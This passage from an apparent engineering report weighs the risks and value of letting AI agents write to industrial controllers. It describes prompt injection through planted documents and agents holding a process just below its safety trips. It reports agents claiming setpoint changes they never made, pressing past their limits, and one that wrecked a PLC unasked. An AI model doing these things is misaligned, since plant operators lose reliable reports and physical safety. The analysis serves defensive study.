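If the PLC accepts the planted 80 °C despite these defenses, the outcome depends on the reactor and the protective equipment around it. The five views differ partly because their supporters trust that equipment to different degrees. Those who expect it to prevent physical harm from any bad write can treat the agent as a financial risk and let it write behind a gate, while others will want a person to confirm each write, or no write path at all.

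Designers of hazardous plants have long assumed that controllers fail and operators make mistakes, so they add protections that respond to the state of the process, whatever caused it. The reactor's trip shuts off the steam at 95 °C whether a valve has stuck or an agent has followed an instruction hidden in a PDF. These are good reasons to trust the protections, but each one guards against only some harms, and some run on the same PLC that the agent writes to.

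### Five layers of protection at the reactor

Safety engineers arrange protections in layers, so that each one acts if the one before it has failed. Suppose the example plant has these five, with invented settings:

| Layer | What it does | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control logic | The PLC recalculates the valve opening on every scan | A single write to the valve's output | A new setpoint, which the logic follows |
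| Alarm at 85 °C | Alerts the operator | Overheating, if she acts in time | Anything below 85 °C |
| Interlock at 90 °C | The PLC closes the steam valve | Overheating when nobody responds | Anything below 90 °C, or a change to the PLC's program that removes the interlock |
| Safety instrumented system at 95 °C | A separate controller closes a second steam valve | Overheating when the PLC has failed | Anything below 95 °C, or an attack on the safety controller |
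| Relief valve at 6 bar | A spring-loaded valve opens and lets out pressure | A burst vessel | Spoiled product, and harm from whatever the valve releases |

Suppose the agent writes a setpoint of 200 °C and the plant has no write gate to block it. The PLC's formula would keep the steam valve fully open until the reactor passed 182.5 °C. If full steam heats the reactor by 1 °C a minute from 50 °C, the alarm sounds after 35 minutes. The operator then has five minutes to correct the setpoint before the interlock acts. If the interlock fails, the safety system cuts off the steam five minutes later. The plant loses the batch, but nobody gets hurt.

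The planted 80 °C value does less damage to the reactor, but it spoils the batch that should run at 50 °C, and none of the five protection layers responds. The engineers had to set the alarm above 80 °C because the plant makes its second product at that temperature.

Alarms and automatic shutdowns can also fail to prevent slow damage. For example, repeated heating and cooling can crack a vessel's glass lining, so an agent that kept moving the temperature setpoint between 40 and 80 °C could eventually ruin the lining without setting off an alarm. An agent could also trigger repeated shutdowns, each of which would protect people as designed but stop production.

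Harm below the trip point can be physical as well as financial. In a dairy, a pasteurization setpoint a few degrees too low damages no equipment but may leave dangerous bacteria in the milk, so dairies usually have a valve that sends underheated milk back. A plant has that kind of protection only if somebody foresaw the particular harm.

Alarms are the weakest of the automatic layers against an attacker, because operators often manage them from the same screen that sends commands. Daily Security Review's *TwoNet Hacktivists Breach Decoy Water Treatment Plant, Alter PLC Setpoints* describes intruders in a decoy waterworks that the security company Forescout had set up to observe attackers. Within 26 hours they had changed setpoints through the operator's screen, disabled alarms and cut the screen off from live PLC data. An operator at a real plant would have had little reason to look for a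 problem.

### Why the safety system must be independent

Several layers protect better than one only if the same event can't disable them all. Suppose that when the reactor overheats, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in 10, the interlock fails one time in 10, and the safety system and relief valve each fail one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is:

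1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose the alarm, the interlock and the safety system all use one stored temperature reading, and the agent can overwrite it. If the reading stays at 50 °C while the reactor overheats, those three layers fail together and only the relief valve is left:

1 × 1 × 1 × 1/100 = 1/100

Sharing one reading has made all four layers 10,000 times as likely to fail together. The safety system therefore needs its own thermometer, controller and steam valve, and the agent must have no way to write to any of them. The interlock at 90 °C doesn't meet this standard because it runs on the PLC.

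The controllers in PLCBench, the study by Zhou and colleagues, had the same weakness. If an agent changed a sensor value in the PLC's memory, the control program acted on the false value while the simulated process continued from its true state. Where the consequences warrant it, the researchers recommend that safety mechanisms not depend on data that anyone can change through the controller's ordinary write interface.

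In 2017, attackers reached a safety system at an oil refinery. CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)* calls this the first attack to target such systems. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports US prosecutors' account that a four-month campaign began in the company's office network that May. The attackers then got into the distributed control system, which operators used to run the process. They could have shut the plant down from there, according to Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*, but they went on to the safety controllers.

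The refinery's safety controllers were connected to control-system machines that the attackers had already compromised (Arabian Reseller, *US Charges Four Russian Cyber Attackers Targeting Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). One of those machines controlled sulfur recovery and the burners. The safety system protected the same kinds of equipment, which could have caused explosions and released toxic gas if it malfunctioned. The attackers could therefore have interfered with both a dangerous process and its protection.

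Their malware, Triton, altered the firmware in the safety controllers' memory. According to IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, the malware was meant to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely. Instead, some of the controllers entered a failed state and automatically shut down the process, which led the operator to investigate. Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON ICS Malware Is Bold and Important* reports that no physical damage or safety incident occurred. The security company FireEye concluded, with moderate confidence, that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do damage. The plant avoided harm because its fail-safe design worked, but also because it was lucky that the attackers made a mistake.

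The Triton attack took skilled people months, and an agent that can change only one setpoint could not repeat it. An agent on an engineering workstation that programs both the PLC and the safety controller would have a much shorter route to the same result. The plant should keep agents off any machine that can program the safety system. A data diode that only lets data out of the safety system would also block the network route, though engineers would then have to make changes on site.

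### What happens after a trip

Even when a trip works, the plant's response can create new openings for an attacker. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, point out that a fault leads people to run diagnostics, switch equipment into maintenance mode and open temporary connections. During recovery, an attacker may be able to reach a software flaw that was inaccessible in normal operation.

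The researchers tested this on a simulated chemical plant with a software PLC and a firewall between the office and plant networks. They had a planning program search for a sequence of possible attacks and faults that ended in a critical failure, and it found none. When they added safety responses to the possible steps, the program found a sequence, and they confirmed every step of it on the test system.

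This is one constructed case, so it can't show how often real procedures create such a path. But it gives plants a reason to decide in advance what an agent may do after a trip. Engineers should trust the agent least when a bad write has just tripped the reactor, but they may be tempted then to give it wider access so that it can help find the cause.

### From an accepted write to a sustained effect

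PLCBench, from August 2026, has the most direct data on what follows an accepted write. Zhou and colleagues ran real control programs on four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, and connected them to a computer that simulated how the tanks and heaters in four processes would respond. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7) tried each combination of PLC and process three times, for 240 runs.

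The researchers told each agent to bring about a harmful condition and gave it the PLC's network address, a description of the process, and a limit of 100 actions and one hour. The agent had to work out the PLC's protocol and find the relevant values in memory itself.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 |
| Read valid data | 142 |
| Made a write that the PLC accepted | 141 |
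| Changed a value that mattered to the process | 137 |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Sustained the harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

Once an agent could read data, almost nothing stopped it from changing a relevant value, because the researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable. The physical process was a bigger obstacle, as 62 of the 137 runs that changed a relevant value failed to sustain the harmful condition. An accepted write is therefore poor evidence of physical harm, at least on these four processes.

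The protections in the control programs blocked the most extreme states but left room just below their limits:

| Simulated process | Harmful condition | Automatic protection | Sustained harm after a relevant write |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | Level above 85% | Forced draining from 90% | 25 of 34 runs |
| Heater | Above 130 °C | Heater off and fan on above 135 °C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated mixing tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60 °C | Forced draining above 90%, or sooner if the level jumps | 19 of 34 |
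| Four linked tanks | Third tank above 85%, fourth between 45 and 60% | Pumps off if an upper tank exceeds 95% | 11 of 33 |

The equivalent at the example reactor would be to hold the temperature at 89 °C, just below the interlock's threshold. In the last two processes, some combinations of values are also harmful, and a limit on one value can miss them. When the level in the mixing tank got too high, the control program started draining the tank but left the heater as it was. Zhou and colleagues recommend that plants guard against hazardous combinations and regions as well as extreme values.

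Three of the four control programs also had a watchdog timer that returned the controller from manual to automatic mode after about three seconds. This could undo a single stray command from an assistant, but it gives less protection against an agent that monitors the process and keeps sending new commands, as these agents could.

The results depended heavily on the model. In runs where the model changed a relevant value, GPT-5.5 sustained the harmful condition in 38 of 40, while the other four models together did so in 37 of 97. The overall figure of 75 in 240 is therefore little reassurance for a plant, because about half of those successes came from GPT-5.5.

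Harm was also more common when the agents had more information about the process. Zhou and colleagues matched 90 of the runs, on two of the PLCs and three of the processes, with 90 more in which the agents also received data on intermediate physical values and the state of the control loop. After a relevant write, the share of runs that sustained harm rose from 44.2 percent (38 of 86) to 64.0 percent (57 of 89) with the extra data. They advise plants not to grant write permission automatically to everyone who needs detailed data. This advice is hard to apply to plant assistants that choose setpoints, because they need good data to choose well.

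These percentages don't measure how often a plant assistant would cause harm after reading a planted instruction. The PLCBench agents pursued a harmful goal from the start and could run their own code. An assistant misled by a planted instruction might send one bad value before resuming its work, and a write gate or a restricted account might block even that.

The assistant's task is easier in one respect, though, because it already has a working connection and a list of named tags. In PLCBench, 98 runs ended before the agent had read any valid data. When the researchers replaced the four PLCs with a software PLC that used one common protocol, all 60 runs changed a relevant value and 30 sustained the harmful condition.

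The study also had no human operators or separate safety system, either of which might have stopped some of the 75 successful runs. It didn't model damage to equipment, so it doesn't show whether 30 seconds above a chosen limit would have broken anything.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, describes a broader laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen. AI models attacked a mock factory with real controllers, achieved all eight goals and, in the last test, moved a robotic arm. The models needed a person's approval before any physical action, so the test doesn't measure what they would have done unsupervised. Some local protections worked, at least temporarily. A controller initially rejected an order to stop, and in one run a local setting kept a model from starting a motor remotely, but the models often found another way.

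Attacks outside the laboratory have had physical effects too. Pogorelec reports that over six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. These attacks show that existing protections do not stop every hostile command, although none involved a plant's own assistant following planted text. The advisory on the Iranian-affiliated campaign also describes intruders who disabled shutdown and alarm logic, which removes two layers of protection before the process reaches a limit.

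### When the agent makes the mistake

A plant can usually tolerate an agent's mistake more easily than an attack. If the agent drops a minus sign and sets the reactor to 55 °C instead of 45 °C, the error resembles one an operator could make, and engineers design for operator errors. Because nobody chose the wrong value deliberately, it is also less likely to fall in the narrow range just below a limit. Protecting the plant may still require a shutdown, as it did when GPT-5 nano mishandled the leaking drum in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant.

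A mistake that damages the controller itself is harder to recover from. Forescout described one in September 2026. Its researchers used Claude Code to adapt a working attack on one model of PLC from the manufacturer WAGO to a similar model. The agent needed a lot of help from a researcher, who steered it away from dead ends and supplied firmware details. The final stage took about eight and a half hours of session time and cost $535.74 in model usage.

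The researchers then asked the agent to extend the attack so that they could control the PLC remotely. The agent tested increasingly complex programs, and one of them wrote to a memory area belonging to the PLC's flash storage, which keeps data when the power is off. This permanently disabled the PLC, which nobody had asked the agent to do.

Forescout concludes that an authorized agent taking a wrong action is a more immediate danger than an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller. The test supports this only in part, because the agent had no valid account and was attacking the PLC through a security flaw and running its own code on the device. An assistant with a tool for changing one setpoint could not have made this mistake. The result is more relevant to agents that install firmware or test new programs, and a plant that wants to use such agents should have them work on a spare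 controller first.

None of the reactor's five layers protects the PLC from a write that disables it. If the PLC failed during a batch, the safety system and the relief valve would still work, because neither depends on it. The steam valve would close if the engineers had chosen one that springs shut when it loses its signal. The plant would have to replace and reprogram the PLC before making anything else.

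### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these tests followed a planted sentence all the way from a document to a damaged machine. The chance of harm from one poisoned document is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(bad write) × P(dangerous state, given a bad write) × P(protections fail, given a dangerous state)

The injection studies estimate the first probability, mostly for agents without plant tools. PLCBench gives some idea of the second, but for agents that were trying to cause harm. Multiplying the two sets of figures would not make sense, because the agents had different models, tools and goals.

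A better experiment would give an ordinary assistant a useful job, such as preparing batches, and the restricted account it would have in a real plant. Some of its documents would contain planted instructions or false figures, and the rest would be clean so that the researchers could count the assistant's own mistakes. The assistant would write to a real PLC connected to an accurate simulation or a small physical rig, with a separate safety controller. Trained operators would watch the process without knowing which documents the researchers had altered. The researchers would then repeat the runs with one protection removed at a time.

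Engineers could study the second and third probabilities without a language model. They would write the worst values the agent's account permits, singly and in combination, and record how far the process deviates and which layers respond. If no permitted combination could produce a dangerous state, even an agent that was often fooled would threaten only the product and the equipment, which would be a strong reason to let agents write within limits. If some combination got past the independent safety system, the plant would have a good reason to remove the write path until it fixed the gap.

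Measuring the first probability would take many runs. If an agent makes no bad writes in *n* independent runs, the 95 percent upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. Researchers would therefore need about 300 runs without a bad write to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. The PLCBench runs averaged about half an hour, so 3,000 similar runs would take about 15 days on four PLCs running at once. Runs with human operators would take far longer to arrange because each would need a trained person at the screen, but researchers could limit them to cases in which the agent had already made a bad write.

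## How much useful work requires write access

A plant that removes an agent's write access loses only the work that requires it. If a person can carry out the agent's advice almost as well, the plant has little reason to accept the risk of a bad write. A read-only agent loses much of its value when its advice arrives too often or becomes outdated too quickly for a person to act on it.

How much useful work requires write access depends partly on whether the agent would change a running process, a control program that nobody has loaded yet, or a controller's own settings, such as its clock. Siemens and Rockwell have put most of their recent effort into the second kind of change.

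### What Siemens and Rockwell sell

Some assistants from automation vendors only give advice. Siemens designed its Operations Copilot to let operators and technicians ask questions about machine data and get guidance on errors. *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (Lim, 2026) describes a similar assistant at Rockwell's Singapore site, trained on workers' knowledge, production data and machine manuals. A technician who has to replace a worn part must walk to the machine anyway, so giving the assistant write access would add little.

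Engineering assistants do need to make changes. In April 2026 Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, which works inside TIA Portal, the company's PLC programming software. It writes control programs, builds operator screens and configures devices, then checks its results and presents them to an engineer. Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, also lists drive parameters and network settings. The featured capabilities do not include loading a program into a running PLC.

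In November Siemens extended Eigen to PCS 7, a control system for chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants. This version works in the engineering software, separate from the running plant. Engineers review every proposed change and use their usual tests and approvals to decide what goes into production. Kersting and Benndorf's programming assistant also left deployment to the engineer.

Siemens estimates that Eigen could cut the time needed for specific PCS 7 tasks by 20 to 60 percent. It advertises the TIA Portal version as two to five times faster than working by hand. Both figures come from the vendor, and the first is an initial estimate. Still, customers seem interested, as the number of paid licenses more than tripled between July and October 2026.

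Some of the time saved comes from tasks that need only read access. Siemens notes that tracing how a single interlock works can take hours if the documentation is incomplete. One builder of car production lines found that new engineers could start contributing within days instead of weeks, because they could ask Eigen how a project fitted together.

Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, a post on an independent PLC blog, describes a test that separates diagnosis from editing. The blogger hid a fault in a conveyor program so that the motor would start only when the start and stop signals were both on. He or she first told the agent to find the cause without changing anything, and allowed it to edit the program only after the diagnosis. A plant could stop after the diagnosis and have an engineer correct the program.

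An engineering agent can still carry a bad value into a plant. Antomatix explains that Eigen accepts PDFs, such as process descriptions, as a basis for new code. In PCS 7, Eigen fills in alarm limits from engineers' lists and checks the result against the same data and the customer's standards. If someone had changed the example reactor's alarm limit from 85 to 94 °C in the list, the program would pass the check, and the engineer would have to catch the error in review. According to Antomatix, Siemens warns that it cannot guarantee the correctness of generated PLC code.

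*Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that FactoryTalk Conductor connects AI agents to Rockwell's PLC programming software and to tools for emulating controllers, simulating machines and building operator screens. On December 3, 2026, Rockwell demonstrated a Conductor agent that writes PLC code on a plant computer with no internet connection (Rockwell Automation, 2026). A program called OpenShell runs the agent in isolation and controls which files, networks, credentials and systems it can reach. OpenShell enforces these limits outside the agent, as a write gate does, but the limits don't cover the values the agent writes.

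### Writing to a test copy

An agent that programs PLCs works better if it can run its code and watch what happens, but it doesn't need the plant's own PLC for that. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent built for the robot maker KUKA. The agent loads each program into a test copy, forces the inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with the requirements. If it edits the program afterward, the software around it discards all earlier passing results and reruns the checks.

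The system wrote code for 65 tasks in which new code had to fit into an existing plant project. Averaged over seven language models, its programs scored 52.2 out of 100 for matching the outputs of a reference program. The best competing method scored 31.4. In a separate comparison using one model, adding the checks layer by layer raised the score from 23.1 to 54.1.

PLC development time fell by a reported average of 45 percent in KUKA's internal projects. Tu and colleagues give no control group for that figure, and a score of 52.2 means an engineer still has plenty to correct. Still, the agent can write freely without access to the production controller. For program changes, that seems much better than letting an agent experiment on the plant.

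### Open-source servers that can change the process

Someone who wants an agent to change live values can download software for it. *Modbus MCP Server*, updated in September 2026, has a tool that lets the model supply a device's address, a register number and the values to write. The model can therefore write to any register on any Modbus device that the server can reach. The sample configuration includes a device named "Boiler", and the instructions include an optional login for the server but no whitelist or value limits.

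Enterprise DNA's directory entry *kukapay/opcua-mcp* (2026) lists "writing setpoints to industrial controllers" among the uses of a similar server for OPC UA. It warns that the server has no security beyond OPC UA's own, parts of which some plants switch off.

Such servers exist for Siemens equipment too. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway for MCP tools, describes a server for the WinCC Unified operator software that includes a tool for writing tag values. It recommends blocking all tools by default and limiting how often the agent may use the write tool. *TiaCommander*, a proprietary server from another developer, offers 166 actions in TIA Portal. These include deployment, which Siemens leaves to engineers in PCS 7.

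Inductive Automation (2025) previewed its own MCP module for Ignition, its SCADA platform, in September 2025. The *WebDev Endpoint Setup Guide* describes a separate Ignition server that already gives an agent tools to write, create and delete tags and to acknowledge alarms. Running scripts on the Ignition gateway is off by default. Operators may take an acknowledged alarm to mean that a colleague is dealing with it, even though a plant might think of acknowledging alarms as clerical work.

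Industrial-AIOps assumes the opposite, that agents mostly need to read. It collects data over 15 industrial protocols and helps find out why a production line stopped, citing the evidence for each explanation. Ordinary code does the analysis, and a language model only chooses tools or rewords the result. The listed OPC UA and Modbus tools are all for reading, but one of the tools for Siemens S7 controllers writes.

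The software disables writes by default. If a plant turns them on, the software provides a dry run, a single-use approval, a record of the old value so the change can be undone, and a tamper-evident log. Restoring the old value would not save a batch that had already spent an hour at 80 °C. The developers have tested the software against protocol libraries and simulated devices, but not yet on physical plant equipment.

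Another server, *wago-plc-mcp-server*, lets an agent set clocks, turn remote login on or off, reboot WAGO controllers and update their firmware, but not read or write process values. In one demonstration, an agent checked the clocks on 16 PLCs and corrected only those that had drifted, which is tedious work for a person and fairly safe to delegate. Rebooting a controller in the middle of a batch would be less safe. According to the documentation, the assistant will ask for confirmation before any write, so a plant should check that its client enforces this and doesn't leave it to the model.

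These servers show what an agent can do, but they don't show how many plants allow it. The OPC UA server had only 26 GitHub stars, a rough sign of programmers' interest, when Enterprise DNA listed it.

### Two agents on a real air-handling plant

The best evidence that language models can usefully adjust a running process comes from the Korea Institute of Energy Research. *Narrow and Deep* (October 2026) tested agents on a plant that dries air for a test chamber, as factories do for rooms where moisture would spoil the product. Several research groups use the plant daily, and a PLC runs its commercial dryer, air handler and chiller.

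Most of the study involved no writes to the control system. The researchers built nine tasks from the plant's records. In five, an agent had to interpret readings, and in the other four it had to diagnose real incidents. In one incident, the dryer had stopped twice outside its schedule. Its automatic control had caused both stops, but an agent that mistook them for a fault could send a technician to repair a healthy machine.

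The researchers varied what the agents knew about the plant. At one stage the agents had only tag names, units and data-quality flags. At the next they also had a description of about 45,000 characters, covering known sensor faults, how the machines affect each other, and lessons from earlier incidents. The researchers ran 1,304 trials with four open-weight models, which had from 9 billion to about 750 billion parameters. They had registered their hypotheses and main comparisons in advance.

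With the description, the share of trials in which an agent avoided the most tempting wrong answer rose from 60.5 to 80.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that gain is 3.0 to 38.4 percentage points, which is wide because there were only nine tasks. The smallest model with the description scored higher overall than the largest without it (0.737 against 0.672). These results suggest that a plant can improve an agent's advice a good deal by writing down what its operators know, without giving the agent write access. They don't show that the models reasoned better, because much of the gain came from tasks whose answers the description already contained.

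The researchers then let agents control the plant in 14 live runs, using only two models: GLM-5.2 (the largest of the four) and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. In each run, the agent could change one setpoint. It knew its goal but had to learn from refused commands which setpoint it could change and by how much.

| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Bring the air leaving the chamber to a dew point of −24 to −21 °C | Warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, give or take 0.3 °C |
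| Setpoint the agent could change | Humidity, from 3 to 7% | Supply-air temperature, from 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs that reached the target | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Time taken after the first command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

(The dew point is the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, so a lower one means drier air.)

Every command passed through a gate, which checked, in order, that the setpoint was on the list for that run, that the value was within range, that no person had written to the plant recently, and that the change stayed within limits on size and timing. The gate then wrote the value, read it back and logged the result. The check for recent human writes stops an agent from reversing a change that an operator has just made for reasons the agent can't see. Nobody wrote to the plant during the runs, so this check never blocked a command.

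The gate refused 25 of the 61 commands. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. Eleven of the 15 were attempts to change the chilled-water temperature, which should be adjusted together with the supply air, according to the plant's description. The agents' good knowledge of the plant had led them to equipment they weren't permitted to change. Since the agents didn't know the rules at the start, the refusal rate would probably be lower in normal use.

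Both failures were in the temperature task, on weekdays when other users' experiments had left the chamber warmer than usual, which may have put the target out of reach. In one run, the agent sent no command for more than three hours but reported five setpoint changes, and gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. Twice it saw that the setpoint hadn't moved, and both times it blamed the plant. In the other run, the agent kept requesting changes after reaching the cumulative limit, and the software ended the run after five refusals in a row.

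In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported changes they hadn't made. Between 24 and 68 percent of the factual claims in a GLM-5.2 run had no support in the data the model had just received, compared with 4 to 19 percent for gpt-5.6-sol. This is also a problem for read-only agents, because an operator acting on their advice would be relying on the same kind of claims. The gate's log gave the researchers a reliable record of what the agents had done.

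Nobody planted instructions or false figures in what the agents read during the live runs, so the 12 successes do not measure resistance to attack.

The study also doesn't show that the agents needed write access. The gate accepted 36 commands, fewer than three per run. In one run, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5 to 6 percent, saw the dew point rise, and lowered the setpoint to 5.5 percent. An operator could have entered both values in under a minute. The study had no runs in which an agent advised and a person made the changes, and it had none with a conventional controller for comparison.

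### When Google stopped asking the operators

Google had moved from AI advice to direct AI control of its data center cooling years earlier. In 2016 it introduced a system, built with its AI laboratory DeepMind, that recommended settings to the operators. In 2018 it let a new version apply the settings itself. The operators had learned from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision.

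The newer system took a snapshot of thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It chose the action that would save the most energy within a set of safety constraints, and the local control system checked that choice again before applying it. Operators could take back control at any time, and the plant would return to its ordinary rules if the AI system failed. These neural networks read sensor data, not documents, so planted text could not influence them.

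Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent under direct control, up from 12 percent when it began. The system was also learning from more data, so the 18-point increase doesn't measure the value of direct control. Google had reported a larger saving, 40 percent of cooling energy, from the 2016 work, but the sites and baselines differed, so comparing the figures doesn't show what direct writing added. The operators' complaint is better evidence. A system that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and few plants would pay someone to enter them all.

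### Putting a price on the delay

Advice loses value when the operator acts late, ignores it or spends too long on it. If an operator had taken ten minutes to act on the first advice in the Korean runs, the dew point would have reached its target after about 25 to 31 minutes instead of 15 to 21. The chamber would have warmed up in 67 to 75 minutes instead of 57 to 65. A ten-minute delay might be acceptable once a night, but not if the plant needed a new correction every few minutes.

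At the other extreme, a process that needs corrections every second is too fast for most language-model agents, and the PLC's own program already handles it. An agent with write access is most useful between these extremes, when a process needs corrections too often for a person to make them but not too often for a model to keep up.

Suppose an agent at the example reactor finds ten small improvements a day, each worth $20 if someone makes it at once. The operator makes eight of them, late enough to lose a quarter of the value, and spends $10 worth of time on the advice:

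advice: 8 × $15 − $10 = $110 a day

direct writing: 10 × $20 = $200 a day

Letting the agent write directly earns an extra $90 a day, or $32,850 a year. If a ruined batch costs $50,000, that gain disappears once direct writing ruins about two more batches every three years. These numbers are invented, but a plant could replace them with its own by running a read-only agent for a few months and recording each suggestion, whether the operator followed it, and how long she took.

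A randomized trial would measure how much write access adds. Each day, the plant would choose at random between its usual control, an agent that advises the operator, and the same agent writing through a gate. Both agent arms would have the same data and limits, and the plant would compare energy use, product quality and the operator's time. The difference between the first two arms is the value of the advice, and the difference between the last two is the value of letting the agent write.

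In slow processes, one day's settings still affect the next day. The Korean chamber has a time constant of about three hours, so roughly 63 percent of a temperature change is complete three hours after the setting changes. After nine hours, about 5 percent of the old setting's effect remains, so researchers could discard the first nine hours of each day's data.

The length of the trial depends on how much the results vary. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two arms, when results normally vary from day to day with a standard deviation *s*, each arm needs about:

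16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)² days

If energy use varies by 10 percent from day to day, detecting a 10 percent saving would take about 16 days in each arm of a trial, and detecting a 3 percent saving would take about 178 days. Plants could therefore find out fairly quickly whether direct writing brings a large benefit, but might need more than a year to confirm a small one.

The trial should also include a conventional optimizing controller with the same permissions. If it saved as much as the agent, the plant could get the benefit of direct control from software that doesn't read contractors' reports.
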